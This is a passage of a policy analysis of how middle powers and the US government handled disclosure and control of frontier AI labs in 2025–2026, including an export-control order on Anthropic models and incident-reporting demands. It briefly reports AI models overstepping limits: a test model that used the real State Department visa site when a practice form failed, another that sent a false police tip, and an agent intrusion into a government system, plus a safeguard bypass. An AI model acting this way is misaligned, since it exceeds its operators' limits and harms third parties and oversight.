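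The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about documents and the other about safeguards. A lab that tests a model for the EU and then fixes a dangerous flaw will probably sell the corrected model in Australia as well. It might not, because many safeguards are filters that run alongside the model, and a lab can easily switch a filter off for one country. The lab sends its report on the flaw to the AI Office, which does not share it with the Australian government.

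Events in 2026 support Christoph on disclosure. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before the public knew, but was much slower to tell Australia's government about the Medicare intrusion. The comparison is imperfect because the incidents differed and the Commission was already in contact with OpenAI. Still, the duty to report to Brussels did not lead OpenAI to report as promptly to Australia.

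Documents that labs publish under EU rules are available worldwide, as are the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to publish. A government without its own law can read these, but it doesn't get the fuller reports or the right to ask follow-up questions. A short statute could close part of that gap by requiring labs to send the government a copy of whatever they file in Brussels. Labs would have little reason to object to the cost, since they would already have written the documents, but they might object to trusting another government to protect their trade secrets.

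## United States pressure: tariff threats and withheld models

The American government could penalize a country for its AI laws by putting tariffs on its exports or by stopping American companies from supplying it with chips and models. President Trump threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules from February 2025 onwards. In 2026 his officials twice kept American models from foreigners, though apparently for reasons unrelated to those rules.

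### The tariff threats

Vice President JD Vance gave the first warning at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He complained by name about the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, but did not mention tariffs.

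Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum that did threaten tariffs against governments whose taxes, fines or regulations placed a discriminatory or disproportionate burden on American companies. Its specific instructions concerned digital services taxes in Britain, Canada, France and four other countries, and European rules affecting online speech. Its general wording was much broader, and officials were to consider any regulation that could inhibit American companies' growth and any practice that could make them put their intellectual property at risk. A trade official could have used either phrase to attack a law requiring labs to hand over test results.

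On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened on social media to impose substantial extra tariffs on every country that kept digital taxes, legislation or rules he considered discriminatory. He also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to those countries. Losing the chips might have been worse than the tariffs for a government hoping to build data centres.

None of these statements named AI safety disclosure as a target. American officials came closest in their letter of April 2025, which objected to disclosure rules in the EU's draft code of practice. The public tariff threats were about other things. When Trump made his August threat, the EU's duties on frontier labs had been in force for three weeks, but he complained about digital taxes and the rules for online services and markets. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral,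 that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation for EU taxes, fines and lawsuits against American service providers.

So the idea that Washington would punish a country for demanding test results is an inference. A trade ministry could reasonably have drawn it in 2025, because the threat was vague and officials had to guess which laws would trigger it. But there were also reasons to doubt it. Britain kept its digital services tax, which the memorandum had singled out, throughout the trade negotiations of 2025 and still signed a technology deal that September. Canada, however, withdrew its own tax under a direct threat to end trade talks. A minister comparing the two cases would have concluded that Trump enforced these threats selectively, and that a duty that cost the labs very little was unlikely to be a priority for him.

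### The June 2026 directive

In his August threat, Trump mentioned chips and technology. Ten months later, his officials showed they could also withdraw a finished model from foreign customers within hours.

They did so ten days after Trump signed an executive order that appeared to rule out such a step. He had delayed the order, on vetting new models, in May, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The slimmer version he signed on 2 June explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). It allowed developers to volunteer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

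On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 was for a limited group of users, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had stronger safeguards against uses such as hacking. Three days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Foreign customers lost its best models but could still use its others.

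The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. Anthropic was losing money every day of the suspension, but it had some outside support. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many security experts who had seen the researchers' report considered the order an overreaction. The administration's case came mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one said that the company had been unwilling to address the problem. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s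 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that anonymous sources were also behind the claim that officials feared a group linked to China might get into Mythos.

The legal mechanism is better established because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A Harvard Law Review essay identifies it as an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to consult anyone first. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

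Lawyers writing for Lawfare thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis. But nobody had settled whether an American company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from someone in Toronto. If it does, the Commerce Department can cut off any country's access to any model by sending a letter. The order lasted eighteen days, which left little time for a court to decide the question.

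### How the controls came off

The department relaxed the order for Americans first. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

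Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but not to Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that selected American organisations could use Mythos 5, and that Anthropic would coordinate with the government before extending access to partners abroad. OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Washington therefore still influenced which foreigners could use the most capable models, even after the export controls had ended.

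Allied governments took the episode as a warning about dependence. "It is never a good idea to have one option," Carney said two days after the order. Some European lawmakers talked of an American "kill switch". Leicht told Axios that downloadable Chinese models could serve as a back-up for some purposes, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration hesitate.

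But neither the officials who defended the order nor its critics connected it with any foreign government's AI rules, and the order took the models away from Americans as well. It is evidence that Washington can cut a country off, but not that it would do so to punish a disclosure law. Canada had no AI law and still lost Fable 5 at the same moment as the EU, which had the strictest one. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but on its face the order barred AISI's British researchers from using the model.

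### The models AISI did not receive

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed this in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

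Three weeks later, as the two companies launched further models, Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

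Much of what people now say about this episode is less certain than it sounds.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in writing |
| The White House asked both labs to withhold new models | Politico's unnamed sources, including a senior American official, and an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody; it is an inference from the timing |
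| AISI was testing the latest models again by 12 October, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, the British AI minister, in a speech |
| Narayan's lobbying brought the reversal about | The Telegraph, with partial support from Narayan's own account |
| AISI has since received Anthropic's most restricted models | No named official |

Mint, among other outlets, connected Mythos 5.1 with the request, writing that Anthropic "appears to have followed" it. Anthropic may instead have been treating the model the same way as Mythos 5, for which it had been coordinating foreign access with the government since July. Sources in the British government gave the Financial Times a third explanation, a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it that same month, so no general ban on sharing models with Britain can have been in force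 throughout the summer.

The senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested both Fable 5 and Astra before release, so either American testers had seen each model first, which is possible, or the policy was newer than the official claimed.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had kept its access to the most powerful models before release. Bloomberg's account in NDTV Profit calls this a reversal of American policy. The Telegraph, which broke the story, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it, and he credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles. However, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The speech is good evidence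 that testing had resumed, but it does not establish whether AISI can now see a model as restricted as Mythos 5.1.

### Would a law have kept the models coming?

Neither company broke British law by withholding a model, which is an argument against relying on voluntary access. The companies reportedly withheld the models because a third party asked them to, despite three years of good relations between AISI and the labs.

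A sceptic would answer that Washington could have overridden a statute too, since an American lab would rather give up British sales than defy its own government. The sceptic could cite the June case of Fable 5. According to Politico, as Bove relays it, the administration had asked Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily and the company had resisted. The department then issued a binding order. If a British law had given the labs grounds to refuse the September request, Washington might have issued another.

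Which of them is right depends largely on whether the US government makes a request or issues an order. The reports from September describe a request. A lab with no duty to AISI has good reason to do its own government a favour, but one that would break British law by complying has a reason to refuse, or at least to ask for the instruction in writing. US officials would then have to decide whether keeping a model from a close ally for a few weeks was worth a formal order, which the lab could challenge and newspapers could print. They might often decide that it was not. A statute would therefore probably have helped against an informal request like September's, but not against an order like June's.

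A legal duty that applied only when a company offered its model to British customers would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Parliament would have needed to cover any lab doing business in Britain, including the models it did not offer there. That would have been a much bolder claim of legal authority, and more likely to start the trade dispute that ministers wanted to avoid. Market access therefore gives a middle power the least leverage over the models that developers consider too dangerous to sell widely.

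Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the restored access would last. He replied that a country which depends on technology from elsewhere must be "clear-eyed" about how long any such arrangement will hold. Supporters of a law can take this as an admission that an understanding between ministers is a poor basis for public safety, though opponents can reply that Britain's problem is reliance on the technology and that an Act of Parliament would not change who owns it. Narayan added that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, so he evidently thought diplomacy was working.

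In this case it probably worked, and in about three weeks. But Britain had unusual things to bargain with, including AISI, whose findings both the American government and the labs use. Kenya or Chile could not expect the same result from a few conversations. Most middle powers had never had access like AISI's, so they would not have risked losing it by passing a law in September 2026.

### Washington's own demand for reports

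While restricting foreigners' access, the Trump administration also became more interested in what the labs knew. Ramkumar traces the change to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model and its abilities alarmed national security officials. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department's testing centre, the American counterpart of AISI, had signed agreements that let it evaluate models before release.

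The administration built this system through voluntary agreements and case-by-case decisions, which the companies disliked. After the June order both Anthropic and OpenAI pressed the administration to set out a regular process for reviewing models, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and Anthropic said the process should be statutory. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for vetting new models, so only the participating companies would know the details (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A middle power that relied on American testing instead of its own might therefore learn that a model had passed without learning what the test was. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump, also voluntary, that promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants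 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The administration's language became firmer in October, after an embarrassing incident on one of its own websites. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website, one in May and the others in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real one, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and reported it in early October. American authorities learned of incidents in their own systems about as slowly as the Australian government had.

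On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had created five days earlier, responded through Axios that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The following week its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

### The legal force of the October statement

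The administration had not made incident reporting legally mandatory, although several headlines reported that it had. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement specified neither penalties nor a means of enforcement. A presidential task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, because that requires an act of Congress, or a regulation or order that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it.

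The task force's plans support this reading. Its charter proposed examining whether the law should require labs to notify the government of breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That proposal would make no sense if the law already required it. At the first formal meeting, on 15 October, members discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Two days later Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", but he was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

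The demand was formally a general appeal, at level one on the five-level scale, but it was stronger in practice because the government making it had recently shut down a lab's best product by letter. A company that hid an incident from this White House risked much more than embarrassment. Anthropic had the most to fear, since its promise to report malicious activity was one of Lutnick's conditions for lifting the export controls. The White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubted that American law covered rogue agents at all, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

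On 16 October, three federal agencies published a more precise set of ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the central term, "control incident", means an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also set up channels for companies to report control incidents and near misses.

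All ten practices are voluntary. But the definition fits the Medicare intrusion well and, as Hoefer points out, applies whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A foreign legislature could copy the definition into a statute, and an American lab would struggle to argue that the wording was unreasonable.

By November the administration seemed keener to encourage reports than to punish companies for not reporting. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force met on the 12th and that Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the reporting system, described progress towards national standards. Members also discussed how companies running critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed official as saying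 that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for twelve months so that AI companies would come forward. The two accounts disagree about who would benefit, and the second has weaker sourcing.

The task force's meeting with the accord's signatories on 3 December set deadlines but created no reporting duty. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. The administration had still not attached a penalty to its October demand.

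By late 2026, the White House's position had moved a long way from Vance's speech in Paris. It also wanted incident reports from American labs, so its negotiators would have found it harder to call an ally's reporting requirement an unfair trade barrier. Trump remained hostile to common international rules, and in September he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The channels his agencies set up send reports only to American agencies. If the Australian or Canadian government wanted the same reports, it would still have to get them from the labs itself or hope that Washington passed them on.

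## How well each explanation fits the cases

The five main explanations for why middle powers asked so little of foreign labs are dependence on American technology, the hope of investment, weak technical capacity, the fear of seeming protectionist, and American pressure after January 2025. Dates can rule some of them out. For example, pressure from the second Trump administration cannot explain a decision that a government made in 2023. When dates don't rule an explanation out, comparing similar countries can help, because a condition that two countries share cannot explain why they chose differently.

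Ministers' own explanations are harder to use as evidence, because a minister would probably say he had dropped a law for growth even if he had done it to please Washington. A statement is stronger evidence when it is embarrassing, as when Carney admitted in June 2026 that Canada lacked the leverage to push back, or when it predates the pressure, as when Japanese officials argued against binding rules in 2021.

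### Dependence on American computing power

If dependence softened middle powers' demands, the demands should have been softer the more a country relied on the United States and the fewer alternatives it had. The reliance is heavy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the EU less than 5 per cent. It found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia or South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that China had 15 per cent of the performance of large AI clusters in May 2025, and calls the roles of Germany, Japan and France marginal.

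Those figures are based on location, but ownership matters too, because an American company is subject to the US government's authority even when its data centre is in Sydney. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A country with few chips of its own can still use AI because, according to the World Bank, computing power is easy to trade across borders. But it will usually have to rent from American or Chinese companies, which run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Catching up is also difficult. World capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a country has to match that growth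 just to keep a small share.

All six cases depend heavily on the United States, so dependence cannot explain why the EU can fine a lab hundreds of millions of dollars, South Korea about $20,000 and Britain nothing. Having a fallback also seems to have had the opposite of the predicted effect. France and Germany argued for voluntary codes in 2023, when each had a young developer to protect, and Canada invested in Cohere without reviving its bill.

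Countries with weaker AI industries sometimes planned firmer rules. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile drafted the most demanding bills that Schwab and colleagues found outside the EU, while countries with stronger AI industries preferred voluntary approaches. The researchers leave open whether countries with weaker industries really tend to propose stricter rules. The evidence is weak because none of the four bills had passed, and drafting a bill commits a government to much less than passing one.

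Dependence could still have made every middle power more cautious. Comparing dependent countries with one another would not reveal this effect, so they need to be compared with governments that host the labs. California hosts labs and passed a binding disclosure law in 2025, but the American federal government also hosts them and still relies on voluntary agreements.

Chatham House argues in a 2026 study of why international cooperation on AI has stalled that worry about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less keen on strict rules. The timing of events in the six cases is a problem for this argument. Ministers' clearest statements about losing access came in or after June 2026, when the American government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, and Australia announced its firmest plan yet five months after that cutoff.

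The "frontier premium" may be a better measure of dependence than chips. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term for how far the best systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones. Losing access to the best model matters less to a government if a free one is nearly as good. If dependence makes governments demand less of labs, their demands should weaken as the gap widens and recover as it narrows. Cabinet advice from 2023 to 2025 that named loss of access as a risk would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published any.

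### The hope of investment

This explanation predicts that governments soften their demands around particular deals and that the ministry courting the labs also writes the rules. Britain fits well. The department that was due to bring Parliament an AI bill instead signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chatham House concludes that the government turned from regulation to securing American investment. Japan fits too, since its ministers openly wanted it to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. Australia released its light-touch plan within days of a large data-centre announcement, but it refused the labs the copyright exemption they wanted.

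It is doubtful that soft rules attract data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to see what makes a site profitable. A year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks $338 million. They estimate that a typical project takes 24 months in the United States, 34 in the UK and 40 in South Korea.

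Their model does not include the cost of AI regulation, so it cannot prove that a disclosure law would make no difference. But a lab would have to provide a test report because it sells an AI model in the country, and building its data centres elsewhere would not remove that duty. A minister who wanted data centres had more to gain from speeding up grid connections than from sparing the labs a report. The prospect of regulation also does not seem to have deterred the companies. Amazon announced its Australian spending while the government was still considering the guardrails, and OpenAI opened its Seoul office after South Korea had passed its law. The explanation therefore depends on what ministers believed about investors, which may have been wrong.

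Ministers also had a different economic motive, to help their own businesses build and use AI. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Ottawa preferred rules for particular sectors because its priority was commercialisation. Australia's Productivity Commission was also thinking mostly of Australian firms. A government with only this motive could have exempted domestic businesses and kept the duties on frontier labs, which is roughly what Albanese proposed in November 2026. In 2025, however, his government dropped both sets of duties together. Either it also wanted to please the labs, or nobody thought the frontier duties were worth keeping on their own.

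One way to separate the two motives would be to look at what happened to a draft rule after a deal fell through. Britain is the closest case, and no bill appeared there even after Washington paused the technology deal.

### Alignment with Washington after January 2025

Of the five explanations, this one makes the most precise prediction about dates, but many of the decisions came too early to fit it. The Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and Canada's voluntary code all date from 2023, and South Korea's legislators set their tiny fine in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. The explanation could still account for four decisions in 2025: Britain's delay, Canada's choice not to revive its bill, Australia's retreat and South Korea's grace period. However, each of these also had a domestic cause that might have been enough on its own.

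The same governments kept imposing firm duties on American technology companies in other fields. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, took effect in the month that the government dropped its guardrails. Schwab and colleagues identified twelve binding provisions in Britain, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The Crime and Policing Act became law fifteen months after Trump's inauguration, so fear of Washington did not stop British ministers from legislating.

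Middle-power governments may have decided that they could risk only a few disputes with the United States, and that test reports were not worth one. This selective alignment would be hard to distinguish from lack of interest, because in both cases ministers would fight for child safety and let the frontier rules lapse.

In 2026 Washington began to discourage middle powers from organising separately. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported that August, saying that governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was probably a new Chinese-led organisation. Reuters could not determine whether officials would send the letter.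 Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier models about five weeks after the Reuters report. The letter came too late to explain any decision made in 2025, though it gives governments a reason to hesitate over joint rules.

A record of an American official asking a government to drop its rules on frontier labs, or of a minister offering to drop them, would prove the alignment explanation. The closest evidence anyone has found is the American mission's letter opposing the EU's draft code of practice, and the Commission published the code anyway.

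### Weak technical capacity

A government without experts might see no point in demanding reports it cannot interpret. Britain doesn't fit this explanation, because AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no statutory backing. The figures for other countries cover different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Testing body | Staff or budget | Legal power over a lab |
|---|---|---|
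| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million promised in June 2026 | None |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million; still recruiting in March 2026 | None until parliament passes the promised law |
| Japan's institute | About 30 staff in 2025 | None |
| South Korea's institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch in November 2024 | None of its own; the science ministry can issue orders and small fines |

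The AI Office is the largest of these bodies and the only one that can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and 48 per cent of them have enforcement powers. Of the 31 designed specifically for AI, only four do: the AI Office, two bodies in the Emirates and a Kenyan office that has been proposed in a bill but not created. In middle powers, therefore, the regulators who can punish companies seldom work in the same organisation as the experts who can test models.

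The order of events suggests that weak capacity more often resulted from soft demands than caused them. The EU adopted its law in June 2024 and hired most of its enforcement staff afterwards. Britain, Canada and Japan set up institutes first, but none of them then imposed a binding duty on developers. If a shortage of experts had been the obstacle, firmer demands should have come once the experts arrived.

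Chatham House, by contrast, treats capacity as a real barrier, noting that regulators lack the computing power, staff and legal authority to evaluate private models or compel disclosure. The lack of legal authority cannot explain why a parliament didn't pass a disclosure law, because the law would have provided that authority. The point about money is stronger. By Chatham House's comparison, the £100 million that Britain first committed to its institute over two years was less than the major labs spend in a week.

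No government could match that, but governments don't need to in order to handle incident reports. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and secure computers, while receiving a report and passing it to the agency whose system has been attacked takes only a small office with a monitored inbox, which Australia lacked in September 2026. Limited capacity therefore explains fairly well why few countries demanded access to models, but it poorly explains why countries did not demand notification of incidents.

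A shortage of qualified staff may also explain some delays. Australia had too few qualified assessors, and South Korea's ministry was still writing its safety guidance months after its law took effect. But both governments announced or enacted binding duties before they had the staff to apply them.

### Fear of seeming protectionist, and the source-code clauses

Modern trade agreements give some legal basis to the fear that imposing obligations on frontier developers would bring a trade complaint from Washington. Many forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling in the country.

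Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, is one of the broadest clauses of this kind. Under it, Canada may not require an American company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. An algorithm here means a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. The main exception, in the article's second paragraph, lets a regulator or court require a company to make the code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, as long as the code is protected against unauthorised disclosure.

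| What Canada might demand of an American lab | Under the clause |
|---|---|
| A report of the lab's own safety tests | Allowed, because a report is not source code |
| Notice of a serious incident | Allowed |
| Permission for experts to question and attack the running model | Allowed, because the code stays with the lab |
| Source code for a specific investigation | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Source code from every lab as a condition of sale | Forbidden, unless a general exception applies |
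| Model weights from every lab as a condition of sale | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because weights are numbers that a computer produces during training, not instructions that someone writes. A government could argue that they are therefore not source code, and a lab could reply that they are part of an algorithm. This dispute would not arise over a test report. AIDA, Canada's lapsed bill, would probably also have been compatible with the clause, since the Commissioner would have needed reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before ordering an audit.

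The trans-Pacific agreement, known as the CPTPP, includes Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore and the UK. Its source-code clause, Article 14.17, is narrower than the North American one in some ways. It covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. It also lets a government require a company to modify its code to comply with the law. But it lacks the North American clause's exception for investigations, so a regulator who wanted the code of a mass-market product might have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for protecting human life. However, the United States left the pact in 2017, before it took effect, and the clause protects only software owned by a person or company from a member country. An American lab could benefit only if it held the software through a subsidiary in a member country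 such as Canada.

Both agreements exclude government purchasing from these chapters, so they do not limit what a ministry can ask for as a customer. Japan also has a digital trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2020, with a clause much like the North American one. The older American trade agreements with Australia and South Korea have no such clause. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave room to regulate technology companies at home.

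None of these clauses prevented a middle power from requiring test results or incident reports. The cases show little sign that ministers feared a dispute regardless of the law, though they might have, since Trump's tariff threats did not depend on what trade agreements said. Ottawa's bill and Canberra's first proposal set no computing threshold and so avoided singling out foreign labs, as the explanation predicts. But both governments then dropped their plans, and neither presented its reasons as a matter of trade fairness. Albanese's later plan covers only frontier developers, almost all of them foreign.

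The wish to avoid looking protectionist explains the form of the rules better than their softness. Japan's procurement guideline of June 2026 asks every supplier of generative AI to the government for the same evidence, with checks before release and after a major model update. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that favoured domestic suppliers in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. But a government can impose firm rules without looking protectionist if the rules also cover domestic companies, as the EU's cover Mistral.

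### Three pairs of countries

Japan and South Korea are both American allies, both negotiated over tariffs in 2025, both make components that American labs need, and both have a small testing institute. But South Korea set a specific duty and a fine for developers of the largest models, and Japan set neither. Dependence, alignment and capacity were too similar in the two countries to explain the difference. Domestic politics can explain it, because South Korea's ministry seems to have needed progressive votes, while the Japanese working group that wanted penalties did not get them.

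South Korea may move further ahead. Schwab and colleagues report that by August 2026 its government was consulting on a draft notification for developers above the computing threshold, which might add part of the missing duty to report serious incidents.

Canada and Australia both planned binding rules with some form of independent enforcement, and both dropped those plans in 2025. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and Australia only around a twentieth. If fear of American trade retaliation had been the main cause, Australia should have kept its plans longer. In 2026 Australia promised a law and Canada did not, as their trade exposure would predict. But by then an American lab's agent had also broken into an Australian government system, and nothing comparable had happened to the Canadian government. We cannot tell from these two cases whether trade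 exposure or the break-in explains the difference.

The EU and the UK faced similar threats from the United States and relied on the same companies, but the EU has a far larger market and had already adopted its AI law when Trump returned. Britain had only promised one, so the same caution favoured keeping a binding law in the EU and not passing one in Britain. This comparison is the best evidence that American pressure mattered, and that a government could withstand it if its rules were already law.

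The table rates how well each explanation fits each case. "Good" means the dates fit and officials' words or conduct support the explanation. "Partial" means the explanation is possible but another fits equally well, or it covers only part of what happened. "Poor" means the dates or the government's conduct contradict the explanation, or there is hardly any evidence for it. In the EU's column, an explanation rates poorly if it would have predicted soft rules.

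| Explanation | UK | Canada | Australia | Japan | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Hope of investment | Good | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial | Poor |
| Alignment after January 2025 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial (enforcement) | Poor |
| Weak capacity | Poor | Poor | Partial | Poor | Partial (enforcement) | Poor |
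| Fear of seeming protectionist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

### Explanations that leave Washington and the labs out

A sincere preference for flexible rules fits Japan best of the five countries. Japanese officials stated this preference in 2021, applied it to Japanese companies too, and wavered only briefly, in 2024. It also explains much of South Korea's leniency, but it does not explain Britain, Canada or Australia, whose governments had each said voluntary measures were not enough before falling back on them.

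Remarks by Solomon and Burnham suggest that some governments may have been willing to impose binding rules on the labs, but not alone. But neither man is on record as offering to legislate once others agreed, so their remarks sound more like a reason for waiting than a plan.

Bad timing explains when Canada's AI bill died, but not why the government later revived only the privacy half of the same package. It also doesn't explain why Britain found time for a cyber bill but not an AI bill.

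The explanation that middle powers relied on disclosure already required by the EU and California fits Switzerland, where expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that the government relies on the reach of EU law. It fits the main cases less well, because Britain, Canada and Japan were relying on voluntary measures before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied in August 2025 and before California passed its law that September.

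Some governments may have kept their rules vague on purpose, so that they could lean toward either the United States or China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies middle powers as "technological swing states" that can use strategic ambiguity between the two. This explanation might fit the Emirates, but it is hard to apply to Britain, Canada, Australia or Japan, which have clearly chosen the United States as their partner.

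### Leicht's case against regulating the labs from outside

If Leicht is right, middle powers had little to gain from firmer rules, so their reliance on voluntary disclosure needs less explaining. He argues that a country's rules on selling AI models in practice also govern how they are developed, because labs cannot afford to build a separate model for each market. He says a lab that finds such a rule burdensome will ask the American government for help and get it. In his view, foreign technology law worked best when officials could negotiate it quietly and companies had adapted before presidents noticed, as happened with the EU's privacy law, but presidents are already paying attention to AI.

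He also argues that a country that uses its limited influence in Washington on frontier rules has less left for its own interests, such as trade or access to models, and that Americans who dislike foreign regulation come to dislike AI safety as well. He wants safety advocates in middle powers to work instead on defences against misuse, on the economic damage that AI could do to countries without a developer, and on preventing conflict.

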